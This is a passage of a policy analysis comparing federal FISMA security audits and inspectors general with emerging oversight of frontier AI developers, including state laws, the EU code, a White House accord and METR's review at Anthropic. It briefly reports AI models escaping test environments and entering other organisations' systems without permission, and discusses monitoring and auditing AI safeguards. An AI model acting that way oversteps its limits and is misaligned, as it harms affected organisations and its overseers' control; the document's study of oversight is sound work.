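| Homeland Security | Effective | Personal information went to a server that had no accreditation | 6.8 million |
| Homeland Security | Effective | A system with personal information had used substandard access controls since 2007 | 2.5 million |
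| Justice | Not effective | Someone stole information about current and former prisoners | 387,000 |
| Education | Not effective | Staff could open private files on student loan recipients | 304,668 |
| Defense | Not in GAO's analysis | An analyst sent the wrong data to a Navy employee | 300,000 |

These cases differ too much to count as six equal failures. Only the one at Justice involved a known theft. In the largest, which potentially affected 6.8 million people, there was no sign of a break-in. Because Homeland Security holds information on so many people, a mistake there is more likely to be a major incident than the same mistake at a small agency.

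One of the cases does count against the FISMA cycle. The department reported the substandard access controls in March 2020, about 13 years after they came into use. The controls had stayed in place even though officials reported on the department's security, and the IG evaluated it, year after year.

Total incident counts are no easier to interpret. Agencies reported 30,819 incidents in FY 2020, about 8 percent more than the year before but slightly below the five-year average of 31,337. Over roughly the same period, many more agencies met the government's security targets. This could mean that the new protections made little difference, or that agencies prevented more incidents and noticed a larger share of those that still occurred.

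Suppose an agency has 100 intrusions in a year and detects 20 of them. It then improves its defences and its monitoring. The next year it has 60 intrusions and detects 36. Its reported incidents have risen by 80 percent, even though intrusions have fallen by 40 percent. An official who wanted to report fewer incidents would therefore have a reason not to improve monitoring.

OPM's experience shows this is a real possibility. At the June 2015 U.S. House hearing, Archuleta said that OPM would never have known about the intrusions without its new security tools. Andy Ozment, a Homeland Security official, warned at the same hearing that better detection across the government would reveal more incidents that were already happening.

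Counts also depend on what agencies choose to report and when. The SolarWinds attack was under way for most of FY 2020, but it does not appear among that year's major incidents because agencies first reported it in December 2020, after the fiscal year ended. Even then, 19 agencies did not report it as a major incident, according to SC Media. Some said it did not meet OMB's definition, and two said they had found no compromised systems or data. Sixteen gave no further explanation.

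A useful study would follow the same agencies for several years and check whether changes in their ratings came before changes in independent test results. It would also have to account for how many systems each agency runs and how much attackers want its data. This would be difficult with only 23 large civilian agencies, especially since mostly the same ones get effective ratings every year. In FY 2020, the National Science Foundation got an effective rating and the much larger Department of Veterans Affairs did not. If the foundation had fewer break-ins, it would be hard to tell whether it had a better programme or just fewer computers to defend.

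### What officials say FISMA did for them

The most favourable evidence comes from the officials who have to comply with FISMA. Officials at all 24 large agencies told GAO that the law had improved their security programmes, and those at 14 agencies said it had done so to a great extent. None of the 24 chose the available answers that it had helped minimally or not at all, or had made their programmes less effective.

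These officials were judging their own programmes, and GAO had no comparison group of similar agencies not covered by FISMA. Many of these agencies would probably have improved their security anyway as attacks became more common, and the interviews can't separate that improvement from the effect of the law.

The most common reason officials gave, cited at ten agencies, was that FISMA had standardised what a security programme must contain. Officials at four agencies said that it helped them justify security requests to their managers, including one at the Social Security Administration who said that the requirements made it easier to persuade management to do more. Others mentioned clearer responsibilities, better communication and the ability to track progress. These benefits are believable, and the officials were in a good position to see them, but they concern how agencies manage security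 and do not show how often attackers get in.

The same officials also described drawbacks. At the US Agency for International Development, an official said FISMA work took time away from managing the firewall and responding to incidents. The Social Security official complained that a single employee who had not finished security training could make the whole agency non-compliant. The agency then had to work on its rating when it could have been addressing more serious risks. Ten agencies said they lacked the resources to carry out FISMA's requirements.

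OPM's history supports the officials' view that FISMA can change how an agency manages security. In FY 2009, the IG criticised OPM for having no central team in charge of security. The director ordered a change in FY 2012, and by 2015 Esser reported that security practices had become better and more consistent. The IG dropped the finding in its FY 2015 audit. The repair took six years, and intruders stole the background-investigation records before it was complete.

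## What AI developers must already report and have audited

No US law yet requires AI developers to bring in an outside auditor for their safety programmes, though an Illinois act will from January 2028. For now, developers publish accounts of their own safety work under state law, the European Union asks for outside tests of the most capable models, and six large companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of 2026. These arrangements cover most of the inner layers of the FISMA cycle, where an agency reports on itself and an IG checks its programme, but much less of the outer layers, such as OMB's common questions and yearly calendar.

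### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) takes effect in January 2027. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes both as very similar to the Illinois act, apart from the audit. All three require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Developers must also publish reports on their models and tell the state about serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. By comparison, a federal agency has seven days to tell Congress about a major incident.

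Neither California nor New York requires an outside party to check what AI developers publish. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that developers assess and disclose their own risks under those two states' laws, while the Illinois act adds independent verification.

In FISMA terms, the two states require the equivalent of the CIO's report but not the IG's. Developers' reports are also harder to compare with one another, because developers largely choose their own measures, whereas CIOs answer OMB's questions. But a developer risks a greater penalty for a false report. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, while agencies that told OMB about repairs they had not made faced no comparable penalty.

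### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, although Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives July 7. Most of the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit duties take effect a year later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 19, describes how the audit would work. The amendment was not the final version, but law firms' summaries of the signed act match it on the main points.

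Under the May text, the audit applies to large frontier developers, meaning companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A smaller company that trains such a model must still publish a short report on it and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need an auditor. This spares small firms the cost, but it also means a well-funded start-up with few customers could train one of the world's most capable models without an audit. FISMA has no such exception, and even an agency as small as the Advisory Council on Historic Preservation gets a yearly evaluation.

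The act is about catastrophic risk, which the May text defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
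- evading the control of its developer or user

A model that gave thousands of people dangerous medical advice would therefore fall outside the definition.

The signed act, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with these risks. The May text lists ten subjects the framework must cover, such as the thresholds at which a model's abilities count as dangerous, the safeguards that follow, and the security of unreleased model weights. Another subject is the risk from models the company uses internally. Covering these models helps close a gap like the one in agencies' inventories, where an unlisted system could escape testing. The developer would also send the state a summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

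But the May text only requires the developer to describe its approach to each subject. It does not specify how low the thresholds must be or how well the safeguards must work.

#### The auditor and the evidence

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as an agency head does in an agency without an IG. To protect the auditor's independence, the May text bars either side from holding a financial interest in the other and forbids payment that depends on the result. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* lists the same protections. An auditor could still be lenient with a developer in the hope of being rehired the next year. The auditor must also have technical expertise in frontier model safety, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

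Auditors get access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer can restrict note-taking and copying, and can require auditors to read the material on its premises. These restrictions make sense for information that could help someone steal a model, but they also make it harder for an auditor to keep the evidence for a finding that the developer later disputes.

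The May text does not expressly give the auditor a right to test a model or its safeguards. An auditor could argue that a test account is reasonably necessary, but a developer might disagree. Testing matters because a policy document could not have shown the EPA's auditors that the agency's data loss tool failed to block what looked like Social Security numbers.

#### The conclusion and who can read it

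The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied". Under the May text, the report also describes any material deviations, the reasons for them and how to improve, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. It must explain the audit's methods, disclose conflicts of interest and include the lead auditor's signature.

The May text doesn't define substantial compliance, so each auditor must decide how many deviations are too many. Inspectors general have similar discretion over what counts as "effective", and for FY 2021 the EPA and the Department of Education received opposite ratings despite identical function scores. The list of deviations should help readers judge the auditor's conclusion, provided the developer doesn't redact it.

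The audit's scope may have changed during drafting. The audit in the May text covers the developer's compliance with the section on frameworks and public statements, but not the section on incident reports. Skadden describes the audit in the signed act more broadly, as covering compliance with the act's obligations. If the audit covers incident reports, an auditor could look for incidents that the developer should have reported but did not.

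Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and, under the May text, to the attorney general. The developer may redact material as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can.

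Under the May text, the state has no clear right to the full report. Officials who ask for access get the report "with redactions". Another clause exempts unredacted copies in the state's possession from public records requests, so the drafters seem to have expected that officials would sometimes obtain one. The developer must keep the full version while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so the attorney general might be able to get it in a lawsuit. OMB, by contrast, receives every IG's scores directly, and the agency can't edit them first.

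The state must publish its own report each year from 2029, with anonymised information about incidents and recommended changes to the law. The May text does not require the state to compare audit results, whereas OMB's annual report includes a summary for every agency.

#### Penalties

Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and Latham & Watkins gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Developers would probably worry more about the publicity from a bad audit.

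The May text requires a developer to comply with its framework, so the deviations an audit describes could be offences, even though a bad audit is not an offence in itself. An engineer who is open with the auditor may therefore be helping to build a case against the company. IGs have less of this problem, since an agency pays no fine for what they find.

The May text also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, though the developer must hire one every year and publish the results within 30 days of receiving them.

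### External evaluation in the EU

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, agree to test those models themselves and to let qualified independent evaluators test them too.

A developer can skip the outside evaluation only if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The second exception is practical while evaluators are scarce, but it means a shortage lowers the standard.

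Developers report the results to the EU's AI Office. If a developer breaches the AI Act, the European Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An evaluator under the code examines a model, while the Illinois auditor examines a company. The evaluator's nearest equivalent under FISMA is the assessor who tests a particular system before an official authorizes it. The evaluator may produce better test evidence than the Illinois auditor but is less likely to find out whether managers kept their promises.

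### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page agreement on the safety of frontier models. Reports differ on its title, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) and *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) both call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Super intelligence is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general.

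webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) says that the signed document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Cato Institute's Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, uses that title too. The signatories, the date and the contents match, so both titles refer to the same agreement.

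Each company agreed to set up four layers:

1. **Operating controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as it intends, during training and after release. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into computer systems.
2. **An internal checking team.** The team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that someone fixes any problems.
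3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses the same question.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

Each of these has a close counterpart in a federal agency. The first layer corresponds to the system owners and the CIO, the second to the senior security officer and the assessors, the third to the IG, and the fourth to the agency head, who receives reports from both the CIO and the IG. The accord's fourth layer may be an improvement on the federal one, because independent directors do not run the company and should find it easier to accept bad news about its managers than an agency head, who is responsible for the programme that the IG criticises.

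The first two layers respond to recent failures. Mascellino notes that Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. But controls are not much use if managers ignore the people who operate them. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff's concerns about model cybersecurity went unheeded months before a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An internal team with the power to insist on repairs might have helped, which is presumably why the accord asks companies to "empower" one.

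#### Deadlines and gaps

The accord had no dates. In December 2026 the companies agreed on some with a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
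| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The auditor must be in place a month before the standards are due. FISMA auditors have also started work before OMB settled the year's questions, but they could rely on the previous year's questionnaire, while the companies' auditors have no earlier one to use. The board meeting is only an aim, and the list sets no date for finishing the audit, so a company could meet every deadline and still have no results a year later.

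The standards in the December list are each company's own, whereas federal agencies don't write the standards they are assessed against. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices together, which could eventually lead to a common set.

The companies also do not have to send the audit results to the government. The task force is the closest equivalent to OMB, because it negotiated the dates and can ask the companies about them. But under the accord the auditor's report goes to the board committee, and neither the accord nor the December list provides for anyone outside the company to read it. An IG, in contrast, reports to both Congress and the agency head.

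Finally, a company that breaks its promises faces no definite consequence. Duball found no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the accord "morally binding". He expected commercial pressure to make companies keep their promises, telling reporters that if something went wrong, "their companies are at stake", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Customers and investors can apply that pressure only if they learn that something is wrong, which is difficult when the audit stays inside the company.

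NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that the companies already did or had promised some of what is in the accord. It also quotes Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, who argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks. The accord leaves room for some of this, since it suggests that turning the four layers into law may make sense.

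An executive order from June 2026 also told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a voluntary process in which developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release, as De Mooy (2026) explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. This resembles CISA's scans of agencies' networks, because it could give the government evidence that does not come from the developer or its auditor. But CISA's scans cover agencies whether or not they volunteer. The White House also planned to share the review framework only with participating companies, according to Forlini (2026), in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Outsiders would then be unable to judge what it means for a model to have gone through the process.

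### The layers side by side

| | FISMA | California and New York | Illinois, from 2028 | EU code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | CIO and agency head | Developer | Developer | Developer | Staff who run the controls |
| Who checks | IG or hired auditor | No outside checker required | Auditor hired by the developer | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Internal team and external auditor |
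| Against what standard | NIST standards and OMB's metrics | Developer's own framework | The act and the developer's own framework | The code and the developer's own framework | Company's own minimum standards |
| Who receives the result | Agency head, OMB and Congress | The public and the state | Developer in full; the state and the public with redactions | EU AI Office | Board committee |
| What follows from failure | OMB can restrict budgets but seldom visibly does | Civil penalties | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Fines for breaching the AI Act | No formal penalty |
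| Closest part of FISMA | CIO's report | CIO's report | CIO's report and an outside auditor's evaluation | Assessor's test of one system | System owners, security officer, IG and agency head |

The second and third rows matter most for what an audit can reveal. In every AI column, the developer has at least some control over the standard, whereas under FISMA an agency head can't change the audit questions, even when hiring the auditor.

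### Following the framework or stopping the harm

The Illinois audit resembles the FISMA evaluations that IGs carried out under the 2002 act, when most questions were about compliance. The auditor compares what the developer did with what the law and its framework required. The accord is closer to FISMA after 2014, because its external auditor must assess whether the controls are "operating as intended".

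Suppose a developer commits in its framework to test each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to add a filter if the model is too capable. An Illinois auditor could find the developer compliant after confirming that it ran the test on time, compared the result with its threshold and switched on the filter. An auditor under the accord would have to check whether the filter works, for example by asking the model for dangerous instructions in many different ways. If the filter let through one request in ten, the developer could pass the Illinois audit but fail the one under the accord.

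The contrast depends on how the developer writes its framework. If the developer had promised to block at least 99 percent of dangerous requests, the Illinois auditor would also have to check whether the filter worked. More precise promises lead to a harder audit, so the law gives developers a reason to be vague. They can also change the framework, although the May text requires them to publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. Agencies had less room to shape their own audit criteria even in 2002, because FISMA measured them against policies and standards that other parts of government had written.

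The accord's wording is also weak because it covers only whether controls operate as intended, while NIST's definition of an effective control also requires the desired outcome. A filter designed to block a list of phrases operates as intended if it blocks all of them, even if users can get the same information by using other words. To learn whether the filter prevents harm, an auditor has to test the outcome as well.

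A single audit could meet the stronger legal duty in Illinois and answer the accord's better question, and a company that hires an auditor for the accord could later use the same firm in Illinois. This would save money, and the Illinois rules would make a redacted version of the results public. But Illinois law does not require the developer to include the accord's harder tests.

Common metrics would be useful even if imperfect. Every IG used the same scale, which allowed GAO to show that agencies with identical scores had received opposite ratings. If six AI companies each hired a different auditor, and each auditor used different standards, all six companies could get a favourable conclusion and no outsider could tell which auditors had been lenient.

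### Federal law and the cybersecurity model

Congress could give the government the formal role that the accord leaves out. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte drafted in July, would establish federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. Its full title, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, refers to both halves of the FISMA cycle.

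The May text also lets developers replace the Illinois audit by complying with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that requires independent audits that are at least equivalent. The accord would probably not qualify, because it is voluntary.

Comments on AI accountability submitted to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, were divided over whether cybersecurity compliance is a good model. FISMA's record offers evidence for both sides. Agency officials credit the law with better security programmes, but it also filled shelves at the State Department with paperwork.

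The value of an audit depends largely on whether the standard controls it checks are known to work, as many in cybersecurity are. Most of the successful attacks in the State Department's own tests used known vulnerabilities, so an agency that installs patches just to satisfy an auditor still becomes harder to attack. Part of an AI developer's programme is ordinary cybersecurity too. The computers that store model weights need patches, strong logins and logs like any others, and an auditor could check these controls against NIST's existing catalogue.

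There is much less agreement on how to make a model refuse dangerous requests or keep it from escaping a test environment. A developer could follow every step in its framework and still rely on a safeguard that a determined user can get around in an afternoon. For these controls, a compliance audit checks only whether the developer did what it guessed would work, so an auditor has to test the safeguards to find out whether they do work.

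## Who could play the inspector general's part

An auditor needs access to a safeguard in order to test it, and some protection from the people who built it in order to report that it failed. Federal law gives inspectors general (IGs) a degree of both. At an AI developer, an internal audit department, an auditor the company hires, or government evaluators working inside the company could do similar work.

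### What makes an inspector general independent

Most of an IG's protections come from the Inspector General Act of 1978 and its amendments. At Cabinet departments and other large agencies, the President nominates the IG and the Senate confirms the nominee. The act requires the President to choose on the basis of integrity and professional ability, without regard to political affiliation. At many smaller agencies, including the one that supervises credit unions, the agency's own leaders appoint the IG. This arrangement is weaker because those leaders pick the person who will review them.

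At a large agency, only the President can remove the IG, so a Cabinet secretary can't fire an IG over a bad FISMA rating. The President must also notify Congress 30 days before a removal takes effect. In his first term, President Trump fired IGs citing only a loss of confidence. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring "detailed and case-specific reasons", according to Law&Crime.

Congress decides how much money the inspector general gets, and the President's budget must show how much the inspector general asked for, so an administration can't hide a cut it proposes.

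The act also gives IGs access to their agency's records, so a FISMA auditor doesn't need the CIO's permission to see a vulnerability scan or the log of a failed recovery test. The IG can subpoena documents from outside the government, which helps when a contractor runs the agency's systems.

Finally, the agency head can't keep an IG's findings from Congress. Every six months the IG gives the agency head a report on the IG office's work, including recommendations the agency has not carried out. *Oversight diminished* (Partnership for Public Service, 2026) explains that the head may not edit the report and must send it to Congress within 30 days, then make it public within another 60.

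### Who the accounting firm works for

Many inspectors general hire accounting firms, such as Sikich at the credit union agency and KPMG at the FBI, to do their FISMA evaluations. FISMA lets the inspector general choose the firm.

Because the IG hires the accounting firm, the IG is the firm's client. The IG sets the scope, reviews the work and decides whether to hire the firm again. If the CIO made those decisions, the same accountants using the same questionnaire could have a reason to be lenient, since they might lose next year's contract over a harsh report.

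The arrangement leaves some bad incentives in place. An accounting firm may hope to sell other services to the agency it audits, and an IG with a small budget may ask for a small sample of systems. But the officials who run the security programme don't control the contract.

### How the protections have weakened

On January 24, 2025, the White House personnel office fired more than a dozen inspectors general (IGs) in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". Their agencies then cut off the IGs' access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry on *Storch v. Hegseth*. Eight of them sued, including the IGs of the Departments of Defense, Veterans Affairs, and Health and Human Services.

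Federal judge Ana Reyes ruled in September 2025 that the President had obviously broken the law by firing 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the required notice or reasons, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025). But she refused to reinstate them. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, she reasoned that losing the chance to serve another 30 days was not an irreparable injury, and that the President could give proper notice and remove them again a month later. She postponed deciding whether they were entitled to anything else until the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the firing of a member of the Federal Trade Commission.

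The removal rule was therefore weaker than it looked. At best, it gives Congress a month to object and requires the President to explain the decision publicly. In this case Congress got neither, and the removals still took effect. The Partnership for Public Service counts 11 of 13 Cabinet inspectors general as fired and notes that some of the replacements have political ties to the President.

The next dispute was over funding for CIGIE, the IGs' council, which helps OMB write the IG metrics. CIGIE's money comes from an account that does not expire at the end of the fiscal year, but OMB still has to release it. On September 26, 2025, the administration told CIGIE that it would not release the funds for FY 2026. Three days later, Republican senators Collins and Grassley (2025), who had championed the law that created CIGIE, wrote to OMB's director to ask why and urge him to reverse the decision.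 OMB later restored nearly $4.3 million, enough to run CIGIE until January 30, 2026, according to Nextgov's *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it* (2025).

OMB thus had the power to close the body that helps it write the FISMA questions. According to MeriTalk's *Trump administration halts funding for federal watchdog council*, Representative Rosa DeLauro proposed exempting IG funding from OMB's control and giving OMB an IG of its own. The funding dispute may be one reason the two bodies reused the old metrics for FY 2026, but OMB also did not issue its usual guidance that year, so there could be another explanation.

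IGs' offices have shrunk as well. According to the Partnership for Public Service, the average Cabinet IG's office had 19 percent fewer staff in May 2026 than in December 2024. In the first half of FY 2026, these offices issued on average 15 percent fewer audit reports and 25 percent fewer investigative reports than their 2020–2024 average. The Department of Education's IG issued 66 percent fewer audit reports, while two departments' IGs issued more. The public waited 106 days for the semiannual reports covering the second half of FY 2025, twice the usual time, partly because of a government shutdown. Release times then returned to normal overall.

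These figures don't show that FISMA evaluations have got worse. The Partnership counted audit reports of every kind together, and a count doesn't measure their thoroughness. There is reason to expect FISMA work to hold up better than most, because the statute requires an evaluation every year and an office short of staff can cut optional work first or pay a firm. Treasury's IG lost 31 percent of its staff, the most of any department, but still issued a contractor's FISMA evaluation of the Gulf Coast restoration council in August 2026.

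An inspector general can meet the yearly FISMA requirement with a sample of one system. An office with a fifth fewer people might test fewer controls, check fewer repairs, or accept more of what agency staff say in interviews. It could still file its scores on time, so Congress would receive as many FISMA reports as before.

### Three candidates for an AI developer

The table compares an IG at a large agency with the usual form of each candidate. A law could strengthen any of them.

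| | Inspector general | Internal audit department | Auditor the company hires | Government evaluators inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | President and Senate | Board or managers | Company | Government |
| Who can remove | President, with 30 days' notice and reasons | Board or managers | Company, by ending or not renewing the contract | Government |
| Who pays | Congress | Company | Company | Government, perhaps through fees on developers |
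| Right to records | Statute | Company policy | Contract, or statute in Illinois from 2028 | Statute |
| Who gets the findings | Agency head and Congress | Board | Company, which may have to publish a redacted version | Government |

#### Internal audit

Internal auditors are employees or contractors who check a company's controls and report to its board. Listed companies and banks commonly have them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how a developer could set up an internal audit department. It notes that the EU's code of practice already requires signatories to assign responsibility for assuring the board, or an equivalent body, that the company manages its risks adequately.

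Internal auditors, like an agency's inspector general, work inside the organization they review. Their main advantage is access. They can see code, logs and incident records throughout the year, with less security risk to the company than admitting outsiders would create. They can also review models that the company uses internally and never releases.

But an IG also reports to Congress, while an internal auditor's findings can stop at the board. The company can dismiss the auditor without telling anyone. Gomez and colleagues cite Jonas Schuett, who earlier questioned whether internal auditors can stay independent in fast-moving companies led by their founders. An auditor may find it hard to recommend delaying a release if the founder controls the board and a competitor is about to release its own model.

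A law could fix part of this by letting only independent directors appoint or dismiss the chief auditor, and by requiring the company to give a regulator notice and reasons before a dismissal, as the President must give Congress before removing an inspector general. The events of January 2025 suggest adding a remedy, such as keeping the auditor in place until the notice period ends. Even then, the company would pay the auditor and employ the auditor's colleagues. Internal audit is a good way to find problems early, but outsiders shouldn't have to rely on it alone.

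#### Government evaluators

A draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Banks already have supervisors who work alongside their employees, a precedent that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pointed to in September 2026 (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Amodei was arguing for private evaluators, but the comparison fits government ones better because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor for finding something awkward.

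If a statute gave them the authority, evaluators could see what they needed even if the company objected, and report their findings to the government without the company's edits. They could also compare several companies and notice if one had a much weaker safeguard than the rest.

The firing of IGs is the best evidence against relying on government evaluators. A statute and many years of custom protected the IGs, but they were still fired by email. Ordinary government evaluators would probably have fewer protections. The government also has its own interests in AI, and an administration that wanted American companies to move quickly might not welcome a report that one of them should slow down.

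There is some reason to think government evaluators would fare better than IGs. An IG criticises agencies run by the President's appointees, while an evaluator at an AI developer would mostly be criticising a private company. Congress could also require evaluators to send their findings to its committees and the executive branch at the same time, so that removing an evaluator would not suppress a finding. And if a developer also had a private auditor, it would be easier to notice when the government failed to report a politically inconvenient problem.

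#### An auditor the company chooses

A private auditor is the easiest to arrange, because it needs no new agency and often no new law. A specialist firm or nonprofit may also know more about AI models than a government office or an accounting firm. The auditor's reputation depends on honest work, and if a company treats it badly, the auditor can resign and say why.

When a developer hires a private auditor, it also decides whether to hire that auditor again. FISMA suggests a remedy: keep the private firm, but have a regulator choose it from an approved list and set the scope of the audit. Developers could pay for the audits through a common fund. The same specialists could then do the work without needing the developer's goodwill to keep the contract. Companies would object that a firm they did not choose might leak their secrets. But agencies face a similar risk when inspectors general send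 contractors into their systems, and Illinois already lets developers require auditors to read sensitive material on the developer's premises.

### METR at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out an unusually deep voluntary review at Anthropic in 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Faster progress gives everyone, including the company's safety staff, less time to prepare for each new model. METR took no payment, so it was not strictly a hired auditor, but like one, it depended on the company's permission.

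#### What METR saw and estimated

METR's staff began work at Anthropic on August 12, 2026 and finished on October 29, putting in about as many hours as 2.5 full-time employees would. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Some of the benchmark scores came from unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the access was better than METR had expected, but that Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not offered the chance, so in FISMA terms it relied mostly on the company's own test evidence.

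Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Part of the evidence was a composite of many benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain.

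The ranges are so wide that a reader would want to see the rest of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

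Anthropic's reason is plausible, since someone worried about a race between developers would not want to publish a guide to going faster. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and an outsider can't tell which motive led to a particular redaction. IGs also withhold details from the public, but OMB still receives their scores. Someone in government could likewise read METR's evidence in confidence, without it reaching competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, goes further and suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

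#### The August risk report

METR also checked what Anthropic had already told the public. In its August 2026 risk report, the company acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR saw a private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

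The public statement understated the acceleration, though it was literally true, like some IGs' answers to the old yes/no questions. The difference between 1.97 and 2 also mattered because, as Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the best sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

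Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thought by November 6 that Anthropic had passed the threshold for acceleration. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that the company had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. METR may not deserve credit for the disclosure, because Anthropic had said in an earlier filing that it might meet the threshold imminently.

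METR had found a simpler mistake in the previous risk report. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about what its models could do and counted one missing answer as a "no". Outside reviewers are good at finding this type of error, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response. METR (2026) also found the report's evidence inadequate, partly because the survey was small and its questions too crude. It still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

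#### Review by permission

Gyges argued in September, before the assessment came out, that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it was too close to the company and had too few staff, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. The objection about closeness now looks too strong. METR publicly suggested a more informative wording for Anthropic's risk report and drew attention to the redactions, which a reviewer doing the company a favour would be unlikely to do.

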